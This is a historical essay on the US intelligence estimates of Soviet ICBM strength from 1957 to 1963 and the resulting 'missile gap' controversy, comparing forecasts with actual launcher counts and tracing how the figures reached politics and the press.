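Kaplan dates the forecast of 500 missiles to NIE 11-4-57, the annual estimate of 12 November 1957. In its summary, which the CIA has published, the agencies expected only about ten prototype ICBMs, in 1959 or possibly earlier. They called even this forecast tentative until they finished the special estimate on the ICBM.

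The figure of 500 appears in that special estimate, SNIE 11-10-57, in December. The agencies defined a "first operational capability" as ten prototype missiles in the hands of trained units at completed launching sites, and a "substantial operational capability" as 500. They expected the first ten between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviet Union could have 100 about a year later, and 500 "about two or at most three years" after the first ten, which meant between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* gives the same range.

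Later writers have shortened or moved the period in which the Soviet Union was forecast to have 500 missiles. Stoertz, in a talking paper of November 1968 that forms part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), gave mid-1960 to mid-1961, apparently because he added two years to the first date and left out the possible third. Kaplan gives the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviet Union rushed, but he took these dates from a 1963 memorandum rather than from the estimate. They are close to the forecast in the annual estimate of December 1958, which lists 500 missiles under 1962, so the memorandum may have mixed the two years' figures, though this is a guess.

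The estimators wanted to see whether the Soviet economy could support a large missile force, so they chose a force of 500 missiles and worked out what it would require. They wrote that they had defined the number "arbitrarily" and had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a programme.

The missiles would go to 50 sites, each with ten missiles and five launchers. The estimators worked out the cost of four versions. In one, costing about $2.5 billion, 50 trains of 110 to 120 railway cars would carry the missiles around the country to prepared launch pads. This plan shows how little the estimators knew about the bulk of the SS-6. The most expensive version, at $3.5 billion, would put the launchers underground, in concrete strong enough to survive a fairly near nuclear explosion. They concluded that the Soviet Union could afford any of the four.

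The production figures were just as hypothetical. The agencies did not know which plants were making ICBMs and had no direct evidence of preparations to make them in quantity. They assumed that output would rise over 10 to 14 months from the six or seven a month needed for testing to a peak of 40 a month. Since some missiles would go to training, tests and reserves, the Soviet Union would have to make more than 700 to put 500 at launch sites. If output rose steadily for a year and then stayed at 40 a month, the total would pass 700 in a little under two years, which made the timetable possible. The estimators chose the peak of 40 a month because it was compatible with the programme they had already assumed, not because of evidence from any factory.

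The estimators were similarly generous about readiness. They had seen no launching sites but thought that the Soviet Union had had "ample time" to finish some. They expected crews who knew shorter-range missiles to retrain in about two months and to be able to fire soon after reaching their sites. Those crews would need another six months to a year of practice to become proficient. However, the estimators expected only about half the missiles to work properly between take-off and target.

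The schedule also required rapid testing. The Soviet Union had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles from Kapustin Yar since mid-1953, including 22 in August 1957. Based on this record, the agencies expected ICBM test firings to increase to three or four a month, and they thought 20 to 50 firings would be enough to make the missile usable.

Taken alone, the passage on 500 missiles is an honest estimate of Soviet capability. But in the first conclusion, on the first page, the agencies said that the ICBM had "an extremely high priority" in the Soviet Union, perhaps already a "crash" one, and that Soviet leaders would seek a "substantial" capability as rapidly as possible. A footnote on the same page defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. A reader who put the two together would reasonably conclude that the Soviet Union was going to build 500 ICBMs as fast as it could. The reservation about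 arbitrary figures came some twenty pages later, in the discussion. The agencies had circulated the conclusions separately, at a lower classification, so some readers may have seen the footnote calling the number arbitrary but never the statement that there was no evidence for such a programme.

### Did the bombers become missiles?

Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence had forecast 500 Soviet intercontinental bombers for the early 1960s, and when the bombers did not appear, it essentially changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

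There is some support for this. In January 1957 the agencies had expected exactly 500 Bison bombers by mid-1960, so anyone asked at the end of 1957 to name a large Soviet force would have had that figure in mind. Stoertz, who did not share Kaplan's low opinion of the process, remembered the same shift in thinking. He told WGBH that analysts were convinced Soviet leaders meant to bring the United States under threat of attack, and believed those leaders had shifted their priority from bombers to missiles.

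But it is doubtful as an account of how the estimate was written. Kaplan cites no document for the substitution. The dates don't fit either, because the agencies kept forecasting a large bomber force alongside the 500 missiles until June 1958. The special estimate also doesn't look like an Air Force document. The Army and the Joint Staff dissented on range and timing, but no agency, including the Army and the Navy, dissented from the figure of 500. And if the estimators had been working out how many missiles could replace the bombers, they would probably have reached a different number. In 1956 they had calculated that about 500 Soviet bombers could reach their targets. Matching that with missiles that failed half the time would have taken about 1,000 missiles.

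Kaplan writes that even the sceptics at the CIA believed the Soviet Union was out to "clobber America". The official view was milder: in November 1957 the intelligence agencies thought Soviet leaders unlikely to start a general war in the next five years. In their December 1958 annual estimate, published as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies added that even with long-range missiles, Soviet leaders would expect such a war to threaten the survival of their regime. The agencies still expected Soviet leaders to seek military superiority if they could get it. A state could also want 500 missiles for blackmail or deterrence without intending to fire them.

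Stoertz gave different reasons in his 1968 paper. The basic trouble, he wrote, was that American intelligence could not get through Soviet secrecy and had too little American experience of missiles to judge what it did find. No country had yet deployed an ICBM, so the analysts could not ask American engineers what deployment involved. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too important and the Pentagon needed figures for its plans. Sherman Kent, the Board's chairman, made the same complaint in an unused briefing note of February 1961 that Stoertz attached to the paper. Stoertz also cited the influence of Sputnik, Khrushchev's talk, the success of the shorter-range missiles, worry about SAC's exposed bases, and the end of the bomber programme, "presumably in favor of missiles".

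Stoertz was defending his own office in a paper that a senior CIA official had requested for the director to use with the incoming Nixon administration. He still said that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, and his list fits the text of SNIE 11-10-57 better than Kaplan's story does. The list explains why analysts found a large force believable, but not why they picked 500. Perhaps nothing will explain that, since they said themselves that the choice was arbitrary. The more important part of Kaplan's claim still holds. The analysts had just watched the Soviet Union decline to build a large bomber force, and they concluded that it wanted a large missile force instead.

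### The Gaither report

While the agencies were working on the special estimate, a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a frightening report. Its chairman was Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped set up the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute. Eisenhower had asked the committee to study civilian shelters, but its members expanded the study to all of nuclear defence and presented their findings to the National Security Council on 7 November 1957. They warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack SAC's bases with ICBMs and destroy most of the bombers on the ground. They wanted the government to disperse and protect SAC's aircraft, build many more missiles, and pay for fallout shelters across the country.

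The committee had good evidence about SAC, because RAND's analysts had shown in detail how few weapons could destroy the unprotected bombers. Kaplan notes that 100 missiles, far fewer than the forecast 500, would have been enough to wreck almost all the bases. According to the December timetable, the Soviet Union could have 100 as early as mid-1959.

The evidence about Soviet missiles was much thinner. The committee had the August test, the Sputniks and comparisons of Soviet and American military spending. For anything more, it relied on the intelligence agencies, which had seen no production and no launch sites. Kaplan lists its members among those who did not know how flimsy the missile estimates were. But they reported a month before the agencies approved the figure of 500, so the finished estimate cannot have caused their alarm. More likely, both groups were reacting to the same four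 launches. The report was secret, but its contents soon reached the newspapers, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) lists both the report and the Soviet rocket launches as origins of the public belief in a missile gap.

### Six firings in a year

On 19 August 1958, the agencies replaced the special estimate with NIE 11-5-58, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. According to Kaplan, the forecasts of 1958 were the high point of the missile gap. By then the Air Force had enough U-2 photographs to estimate the floor space of Soviet missile factories. Its analysts repeated the calculation they had made for the Bison plant and got a total close to their existing one.

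Meanwhile the tests had nearly stopped. The CIA's scientific staff, under Herbert Scoville and his missile specialist Sidney Graybeal, tracked the firings by radar and by the missiles' radio signals. By August 1958, a year after the first test, they had counted six ICBM firings, four of which seemed to have come down in the target area. The agencies had expected the programme to reach three or four firings a month, a rate at which six would have taken two months.

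Colonel Thomas Lanphier's contacts told him that the Soviet Union was carrying out far more missile tests than the CIA reported and that somebody was keeping the information from Allen Dulles. Lanphier passed this on to Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the hearings on the bomber gap two years earlier. Lanphier, a wartime fighter pilot, had been Symington's assistant when Symington was Secretary of the Air Force. He now worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM.

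Symington went to see Dulles in late July 1958 and returned on 6 August with Lanphier. Stoertz took notes. Neither Stoertz nor Dulles had heard of any extra tests, and Dulles asked Colonel Earl McFarland, an Air Force officer who ran the agencies' joint committee on guided missiles, to search for them. At a third meeting in mid-August, McFarland reported that he had found none and that the number was still six.

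The committee suspected that Lanphier's sources had mixed up different kinds of missile. The American radar in Turkey could observe both Soviet test ranges, and a count that included the shorter-range missiles at Kapustin Yar would easily have reached dozens. Nobody ever established where the story came from. Stoertz told WGBH that Convair had an obvious interest in it, but he thought that Lanphier and his colleagues knew their subject and sincerely believed the Soviet Union must be well ahead.

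Lanphier's reasoning was better than his information. He said that at Convair a missile needed at least 20 test flights before anyone could call it ready, and that building the sites and moving the missiles to them took more time. If the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs by August 1958, it could not have 100 in 1959 or 1960, so either the CIA was missing tests or the National Intelligence Estimate was wrong. Dulles could hardly dispute the 20-test minimum, because the intelligence agencies used the same figure. Lanphier assumed that the estimate was right and looked for the missing tests. Symington took the same view to Eisenhower on 29 August. The president answered that the senator's informants could not know everything known at the top of the intelligence system, but he did not mention the U-2 or the Turkish radar.

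Over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly came to accept the other possibility. They were slow because a pause in testing could mean either that the missile had failed and the engineers were redesigning it, or that it had succeeded and the factories were preparing to produce it. Dulles and his staff also had no better estimate to replace the old one.

### "Mass production"

During this pause, on 5 February 1959, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Bird and Bird trace such misleading Soviet statements about missiles back to January 1957, before any ICBM had flown.

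The CIA gave the claims to Roland Inlow, who ran its small branch for research on guided missiles. That winter he reported only limited new evidence on the ICBM. He asked the division that monitored foreign broadcasts to analyse Soviet leaders' statements. In a June paper on the results, he and Edward Proctor accepted as fact that mass production had begun. Inlow had already accepted this in a January memorandum for the White House, so he must have been relying then on statements made before the February speech.

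Proctor had led the CIA's challenge to the Air Force's bomber figures, so it is odd that he took Khrushchev's word about Soviet production. Parkinson and Potter do not explain why he did. One likely reason is that Soviet announcements had a good record. TASS had told the truth about the test in August 1957, and two Sputniks had followed. Another is that the claim matched what the analysts expected and they had nothing to check it against. They had photographs of individual Bison bombers, but for the ICBM they had no serial numbers, no identified assembly line and no missile outside the test range. Stoertz later conceded to WGBH that Khrushchev had "deceived us somewhat".

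The analysts were also used to the idea that the Soviet Union could have missiles they had not detected. When Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with rockets during the Suez crisis of 1956, Dulles had called Stoertz and others to his office to ask what they knew about missiles in the field. They had found none, but they told him that the Soviet Union had probably deployed some shorter-range missiles that American intelligence had failed to find.

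### The Hyland panel

A group of outside experts, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, advised Dulles on Soviet missiles. Its members came from the armed forces' missile programmes and from industry, so they knew better than most intelligence analysts what it took to develop a missile. When they met in November 1958, the Soviet Union had fired ten ICBMs, and they expected another 20 to 30 firings by July 1959. When they met again on 24 August 1959, there had been 15.

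That made 25 in all, where they had expected 30 to 40. The exact count is a little uncertain. In an update to their 1959 missile estimate, published as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies reached a total of 25 only after seven more successful firings since early November 1959. The agencies probably left out failures, while the panel included them. On either count, the Soviet Union had fired fewer than two ICBMs a month between the two meetings, about half the rate the agencies had predicted in 1957.

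The panel concluded that the programme's pace was "deliberate" and dropped the idea of a crash effort. It expected only about ten operational missiles in the near future. It picked a likely site at Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia, where analysts had seen construction resembling that at Tyura Tam. The Soviet Union abandoned work at Polyarnyy Ural during 1959, but Parkinson and Potter could not discover why.

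Yet the panel still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 missiles, ready by late 1962, though it meant this as an upper limit. Its members had learned that the Soviet program was moving slowly, but not how large a force Soviet leaders wanted. A slow program could still reach 500 missiles at a later date, so the panel chose one after the latest in the 1957 estimate. The Soviet Union was also still testing the SS-6, and the panel saw no sign of a second type of ICBM, so its members had no doubt that the SS-6 would be deployed. They did not think it likely that Soviet leaders would go on testing a missile for two years and then buy hardly any.

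By this time the number also had a better basis. In December 1957 it had been an arbitrary figure used in a costing exercise. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet attack forces, which the agencies approved in February 1960, discussed a programme of 400 to 500 ICBMs in terms of the missile's reliability and accuracy. This suggests that the figure now came from a calculation of how many missiles an attack on American bases would need.

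NIE 11-5-59, the agencies' missile estimate of 3 November 1959, adopted the panel's view of the pace of the Soviet programme. It described the programme as orderly and assumed, for planning purposes, that the first ICBMs would be operational on 1 January 1960, but it did not say how many would follow.

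## 1959–1960: the intelligence agencies disagree

Three months later, the agencies gave a figure for the Soviet missile force in NIE 11-8-59. Their heads, who now met as the United States Intelligence Board, approved the estimate on 9 February 1960, two months late. Kaplan writes that the analysts had delayed it while they searched their data for more ICBM tests or a launch site, and that they found neither. The agencies still forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961.

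Parkinson and Potter, in the study that Bird and Bird reprint, compare the forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis showed had existed:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961 and four or five times too high for mid-1963. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was seven times too high.

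### Two changes of method

The agencies now counted missiles on launchers, rather than just missiles as in earlier estimates, because a missile without a launcher could not be fired in the first salvo of a war. By 1960 they also knew more about what a launcher required, including guidance and fuelling equipment and crew housing.

The new figures counted only missiles on launchers, which made them look lower than the old ones. In the costing exercise of December 1957, each site had ten missiles and five launchers, so the famous figure of 500 missiles would have counted as 250 launchers. The agencies now assumed fewer spare missiles, and thought a force with 140 to 200 missiles on launchers would have 175 to 270 in all.

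The second change was to forecast what the Soviet Union would probably build. The agencies had done this for bombers in June 1958, but never for ICBMs. They explained their reasoning in the conclusions of the United States Intelligence Board's estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would make the Soviet Union very sure of severely damaging SAC's air bases and the unprotected American missile sites. But building that many would require a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. Even against a force that size, American bombers already in the air, some protected missiles, and carriers and submarines at sea could strike back. The majority concluded that Soviet leaders would not undertake a crash programme for something less than "decisive military superiority", and would probably settle for a force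 large enough to deter an American attack, or to strike first if they thought one was coming.

This argument was a reason to expect fewer than 400 launchers, but the figures of 140 and 200 could not be derived from it. Parkinson and Potter explain that 140 matched the output of one missile plant and 200 the output of two. According to the CIA's *Testimony for the Senate Aeronautical and Space Sciences Committee*, a memorandum of a meeting in January 1960, the agency assumed that one plant was making ICBMs and that a second might follow. The bomber forecast had also relied on a second plant, which never existed.

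Within the range, the Army and the Navy chose about 140. The State Department and the Joint Staff preferred the high end because they thought Soviet planners would find the advantage worth some extra effort. The Air Force did too, and all the agencies agreed that more than 200 was unlikely. For the next year and a half, then, the Air Force's forecast was within the consensus.

Air Force Intelligence disagreed with the consensus about the years after 1961, for reasons that had little to do with evidence about missiles. Its head, Major General James Walsh, wrote in a long footnote that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence. He argued that they would know their own calculations might be wrong, and that if they meant to threaten other countries with their missiles, they would also have to allow for a desperate American attack. He concluded that they would aim for decisive superiority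 and would have 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. Nobody could test this claim with a radar or a camera. The majority thought Soviet aims were more moderate, but that was also a judgment about what a few men in Moscow wanted.

### The "new yardstick"

Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense until December 1959, had told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, he was the star witness when Senator Lyndon Johnson opened an investigation of American defences in early 1959, as Khrushchev was boasting of missiles coming off an assembly line.

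McElroy's three-to-one ratio compared the most missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the Pentagon planned to build. He was careful to say so, but the ratio was easier to remember without that qualification.

His successor, Thomas Gates, dropped both the condition and the ratio. On 13 January 1960 Gates testified to a House subcommittee, which Allen Dulles had just briefed for two days. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1961* (1960) prints the open part of the hearing. Gates said that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical" Soviet capability, and that the agencies now had, for the first time, an estimate of "what the Soviet Union probably will do". On that basis, the Soviet Union might at times have "a moderate numerical superiority" over the next three years, with the largest difference in 1962. Gates said that even a surprise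 attack with every Soviet missile would not destroy enough American forces to make the attack rational.

George Mahon, the subcommittee's chairman, called the presentation by Gates and the military the most "rosy and reassuring" he had ever heard. He pressed Gates several times for a new ratio to replace three to one. Gates did not want to discuss numbers in public and argued that they meant little without considering the missiles' accuracy, the warning time and the strength of the shelters around the targets. The Pentagon later said in writing that the Soviet lead would be smaller than it had previously estimated, but did not say how large it would be.

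Many people found this suspicious. One newspaper reported Senator Symington's view under the headline "Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says". Rovere (1960), in *The Missile Gap*, told British readers that people had taken Gates to mean that the CIA had somehow learned that Soviet production was less impressive than the Russians claimed. The Department of Defense's own biography of Gates calls his reliance on Soviet intentions "debatable".

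The critics had a reasonable point, because an official who wants a smaller defence budget can always conclude that the enemy's intentions are modest, while a capability estimate at least gives an upper limit. Gates also made the new estimate sound firmer than it was. The agencies had not yet formally approved it, and its figures depended on guesses about factories and Soviet aims. But the old comparison was worse, because it set a Soviet maximum against an American plan, and the maximum came from a figure that the estimators themselves had called arbitrary. Even the new forecast was much too high, so the critics were wrong to think that Gates was hiding a larger Soviet force.

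On 20 January Dulles met the staff of the Senate committees that were about to question him. They asked how far Gates's testimony agreed with the CIA's estimates and whether the agency knew of any launch sites. Dulles said it knew of none. They asked to read the estimate at the CIA's offices, and he refused on principle. One of them, Max Lehrer, asked about the margin of error. Dulles answered that the count of actual tests was fairly firm but the projected numbers of missiles were less so. After Dulles left, an official told Lehrer that the accuracy of the estimates would be extremely difficult to quantify because so much depended on judgment.

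Johnson called two Senate committees together for the closed hearing on 29 January. He said they wanted to know how serious the threat was and why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles repeatedly denied that the lower figures came only from a new yardstick. He said the agency had more evidence than before and could now get some idea of Soviet plans. He showed that 15 of the 21 successful Soviet ICBM firings had taken place in 1959, and he described a measured, orderly programme with "a few, say ten" missiles ready. He thought Khrushchev believed he could win the world without a war. Senator Henry Jackson disagreed and said Khrushchev would start a war if he could destroy his enemy and survive.

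A special counsel, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined Dulles until 5.35 in the afternoon. Parkinson and Potter call it the roughest of the missile-gap hearings. Dulles was partly right, since the slow pace of testing was evidence against a crash programme. But the tests could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, which was what the senators most wanted to know.

### Ninety-five suspected sites

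Dulles came away angry and ordered a review of everything the agencies knew about Soviet ICBM deployment. Roland Inlow reported for the CIA that no agency had identified a launch site. The CIA's research on ICBM deployment amounted to the full-time work of 10 to 12 analysts. Inlow doubted that doubling or tripling that number would help much in the next year or two, because the analysts had so little to study.

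The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites and had briefed the United States Intelligence Board on it, but it had not shared the evidence with the joint committee on guided missiles. Colonel McFarland, the committee's chairman, had to demand a written version from his own service.

*Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, describes how joint working groups then went through the list. The first group met in February, with members from all three services, the CIA and the NSA. In April it reported that the test range at Tyura Tam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. A permanent group with an Air Force chairman then re-examined the suspected locations in more detail, at about six a day.

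According to Parkinson and Potter, the group sorted about 95 locations into six categories. It listed only Tyura Tam as confirmed, none as probable, and four as possible: Kapustin Yar, Plesetsk, Polyarnyy Ural and Ust'-Ukhta. Another 12 were undetermined, and the remaining 78 or so were doubtful or negative. The group was right to keep Plesetsk, in northern Russia, among the possible sites, because it turned out to be an SS-6 base.

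Meanwhile the CIA gathered its missile experts into a Guided Missile Task Force of about 30 analysts, which began work in April 1960 under Edward Proctor, with Inlow as his deputy. The analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy an ICBM, then looked for the same activity in the Soviet Union. Inlow concluded that deploying 500 missiles on the schedule in the estimates would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, and many factories. If the number of workers rose in proportion to the number of missiles, even 150 missiles would have required about 150,000 workers. The agencies had found no trace of such an effort.

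This was the best argument anyone had yet made against the large forecasts. It was based on an estimate of how much evidence there should have been if the forecasts were right, so the lack of evidence counted against them. One weakness was that the Soviet Union might deploy missiles more simply than the Americans did. The estimators also had a rule against such reasoning. Stoertz wrote in his 1968 CIA paper that they had concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment", and that they had meant to adjust their figures fairly gradually.

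Some officers in SAC's intelligence staff thought the missing missiles were hidden. Kaplan describes briefings in which George Keegan showed photographs of barn silos and medieval monasteries that he believed contained ICBMs. Such photographs could not disprove the claim, but the SS-6 would have been hard to hide in these buildings. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so it needed large support facilities nearby.

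### What the U-2 could not show

Photographs could have settled the argument, but the U-2 made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union in four years. Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. The analysts expected launch sites to be near railways, since only trains could move such large missiles, but the U-2 had not covered all the lines or reached Plesetsk.

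A rough calculation suggests that the empty photographs were weak evidence against the Soviet Union having a few missile sites, but stronger evidence against it building dozens. Suppose the U-2 had photographed one-tenth of the places where a site might be, and that each site had five launchers. The 35 launchers forecast for mid-1960 would fill seven sites, and the chance of missing all seven would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. The 140 launchers forecast for mid-1961 would fill 28 sites, many of which should already have been under construction in 1960. The chance of missing all 28 would be 5%. These figures are only approximate because the flights did not sample the country at random and many of the photographs were old.

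On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off to photograph Tyura Tam, the northern port of Severodvinsk, and suspected ICBM complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Soviet air defences shot him down over Sverdlovsk, and the overflights ended. Parkinson and Potter think that his photographs would have identified launch facilities at both Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Analysts might also have connected Yur'ya and a new launch complex at Tyura Tam with a second type of ICBM, which would have cast doubt on the assumption behind all the forecasts, that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers.

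The photographs might not have lowered the estimate. They would have given the analysts their first confirmed sites outside the test range, and the Air Force could have argued that many more must exist. Disproving that would have required photographing nearly every place where a site could be, which one flight could not do.

### Three programmes and 36 footnotes

After the U-2 flights ended, the agencies had to write their next estimate from much the same evidence as before. This was the United States Intelligence Board's NIE 11-8-60, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, approved on 1 August 1960. In its conclusions, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the rate of ICBM production and could not identify any troops training with the missile or any launch site outside the test ranges. They had therefore relied partly on "argument and analysis deduced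 from more general considerations", such as Soviet strategic ideas and the apparent pace of the programme.

This time they did not manage to agree on a range. They described three possible programmes, and each agency said which it believed:

| Programme | Launchers by mid-1963 | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Director of Central Intelligence |
| B | 700 | Air Force |
| C | 200 | Army and Navy |

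The State Department, the Joint Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense took positions between programmes A and B. The agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes, and according to Parkinson and Potter, each agency used its footnotes to support its own short-term interests. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, less than half the number in even the lowest programme.

Six months of review had mostly pushed the agencies further apart. The Air Force raised its figure for mid-1963 from 640 to 700, while Dulles's figure of 400 was the midpoint of the February range. The Army and the Navy made the largest change, cutting their projection for mid-1961 from about 140 launchers to about 50. Kaplan places these lower figures in the February estimate, but they date from August.

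The Army's intelligence chief wrote that it had changed its position because much of the direct evidence was negative, and "its rejection as insufficient leads to unrealistic over-estimation". He saw no sign that the Soviet Union had made more ICBMs than it needed for testing. He also doubted that it could have fired more than a few at North America at the start of the year, probably from the test facilities. The Navy thought there was too little information to say that even the first ten were ready. The Air Force's intelligence chief, however, saw no reason why programme B should not keep growing at the same rate until 1965, since no evidence contradicted it.

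Hardly anyone at the CIA or in the Air Force took the low figures seriously. One reason was that the Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Another was that the Navy had been badly wrong before by guessing low. Kaplan writes that Keith Brewer, the head of its intelligence office, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Navy later estimated that the Soviet Union had only about a fifth as much nuclear material as the other agencies thought. Kaplan thinks the most important reason was that, even on Dulles's lower figures, SAC would soon be in danger.

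### When SAC's bases would be in danger

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had done the most to make officials worry about SAC's bases. He and a colleague described the danger in a secret report, R-290, finished before Sputnik. He made the case publicly in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He argued that a bomber deterred nobody unless it could survive the first attack, get through and do enough damage, whereas most writers on defence assumed that the United States could always retaliate. Simply comparing missile numbers was misleading, he wrote, because a country could have more weapons than its enemy and still lose most of them in the first hour.

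RAND's argument about SAC's vulnerability is sound, but its urgency depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. RAND's analysts tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 ICBMs, which they thought was cautious because the estimates they had read gave 500, and found that SAC was still vulnerable. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, so RAND received only the Air Force's figures, or SAC's higher ones. According to Kaplan, almost none of its analysts knew that some agencies expected far fewer missiles.

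To work out when the bases would be in danger, the agencies first needed to know how many missiles it took to destroy a base. That number depends on the missile's accuracy and reliability and on how well the target is protected. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of the circle, centred on the target, in which half the missiles land. According to the CIA memorandum, Dulles told the Senate staff in January 1960 that this radius was about three nautical miles for the Soviet ICBM with one type of guidance and five with another.

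A simplified example shows how much accuracy matters. If missiles scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one lands within a distance *d* is 1 − 0.5^((*d*/*r*)²), where *r* is the radius that catches half of them. Suppose a warhead wrecks the bombers on an airfield if it lands within five miles, and 60% of missiles work. With an *r* of three miles, each missile has a 51% chance of success, and an attacker needs four to be 90% sure of destroying the base. With an *r* of five miles, each has a 30% chance, and the attacker needs seven. For 50 bases, the attacker needs 200 missiles in the first case and 350 in the second.

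Protection makes a much bigger difference. If a warhead must land within one mile to destroy a missile in a concrete shelter, the attacker needs about 51 missiles for that one target, even with the better guidance. The agencies thought 1961 would be the Soviet Union's best opportunity because the United States planned to bring many protected missiles into service after that. The number of Soviet missiles needed for a successful attack would then rise steeply.

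The agencies wrote in NIE 11-8-60 that the results of their calculations varied too much with the assumptions to show how large a force the Soviet Union wanted. They still used such calculations to estimate when each programme would become dangerous. They expected either programme A or programme B to be large enough to threaten SAC's bases at the start of 1961. Programme B would give Soviet planners high assurance of severely damaging most of these bases in the first salvo by about mid-1961, and programme A would do so late in the year.

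Programme A was little more than half the size of Programme B by 1963, yet it delayed the danger by only about six months, because the date depended on when the force had enough launchers to hit the bases and hardly at all on its final size. Bird and Bird report that Programme B had about 200 launchers in mid-1961, so the number needed was apparently near 200. The midpoint of February's joint forecast was 170 launchers in mid-1961 and 300 a year later. A force growing steadily between those figures would pass 200 in the autumn of 1961.

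That was a much lower requirement than the 400 to 500 launchers in the February estimate, but the two figures weren't directly comparable, because the earlier one included unprotected missile sites and was based on "very high" assurance. The choice between these standards could change the date of the danger by a year or more, which is more than the difference between the CIA's programme and the Air Force's.

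The United States would also not have been helpless if its bases were damaged. The Air Force had begun spreading its bombers over more airfields and planning to keep some in the air, but it resisted putting them in underground shelters, which it said might cost $10 billion or more. Gates relied on such measures, and on the Navy's carriers and missile submarines, when he told Congress that a Soviet surprise attack would not be rational.

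SAC's bases were out of danger in 1961 only under programme C, the Army's and Navy's estimate. The Soviet Union could still have devastated the main American cities at some point that year, but SAC would have had little to fear before mid-1963. By then, Kaplan notes, the United States would have several Polaris submarines at sea, each carrying 16 missiles, and the first Minuteman ICBMs in protected sites. The Army and the Navy expected about 50 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, still some 12 times the real number.

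## 1958–1963: the missile gap in American politics

The agencies kept their estimates secret, but newspapers were publishing figures for Soviet missiles by 1958. The agencies disagreed over three programmes in August 1960, and by that year's presidential election the missile gap had become one of the Democrats' main arguments against the Eisenhower administration.

### The numbers that reached the public

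In July 1958 Joseph Alsop, a syndicated Washington columnist, published totals of American and Soviet ICBMs for each year from 1959 to 1963. He based them on American intelligence estimates, according to *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips, 1959), a magazine article that repeated the figures. The last column of this table gives the number of Soviet launchers in the middle of each year, as shown by later analysis.

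| Year | American ICBMs (Alsop) | Soviet ICBMs (Alsop) | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1960 | 30 | 500 | 4 |
| 1961 | 70 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 1962 | 130 | 1,500 | 38 |
| 1963 | 130 | 2,000 | 91 |

Alsop's first two Soviet figures match the fastest schedule in the special estimate of December 1957, which stopped at 500 missiles. His total then keeps growing by 500 a year, close to the peak output of 40 missiles a month that the agencies had assumed in their costing exercise. Perhaps Alsop or his source simply extended that assumed output for three more years. The estimators had called the figure of 500 arbitrary, but it reached readers of the column as an intelligence finding.

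Phillips, a retired Army brigadier general, saw every reason to believe that the Soviet Union would meet Alsop's figures. He also wrote that the United States had located at least seven Soviet ICBM launch sites in western Russia. Fifteen months later a joint working group reviewed all the evidence and could confirm only the test range. On 8 January 1959 Grogan (1959), an assistant to CIA director Allen Dulles, collected these articles in a memorandum, along with a new column in which Alsop praised Phillips's article, which relied partly on Alsop's own numbers.

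Many of the leaks came from the Air Force. The historian Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Air Force leaked its estimates on purpose and that Alsop and others built their case on them. Eisenhower thought much the same. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, told Helgerson (2012), for the CIA history *Getting to Know the President*, that the president blamed constant contact between Congress and parts of the intelligence community, especially the Air Force. Senator Stuart Symington made little secret of where his own figures came from. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, he told the president that when Dulles asked him about their source in August 1958, he answered, "From your own and other elements of the national intelligence system".

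Testimony from closed hearings also leaked. In early 1959 Dulles testified in secret to a Senate subcommittee, and Time's *Intelligence Gap?* soon reported that the estimates of Soviet missiles were based on what the Soviet Union could produce, because nobody knew what it was producing. Some senators found this more worrying than the missile gap. In January 1960 Dulles told another closed hearing that few Soviet missiles were ready, but according to The Spectator (1960), several senators said afterward that his view of the gap was bleak and almost despairing. They were presumably thinking of the forecast for later years.

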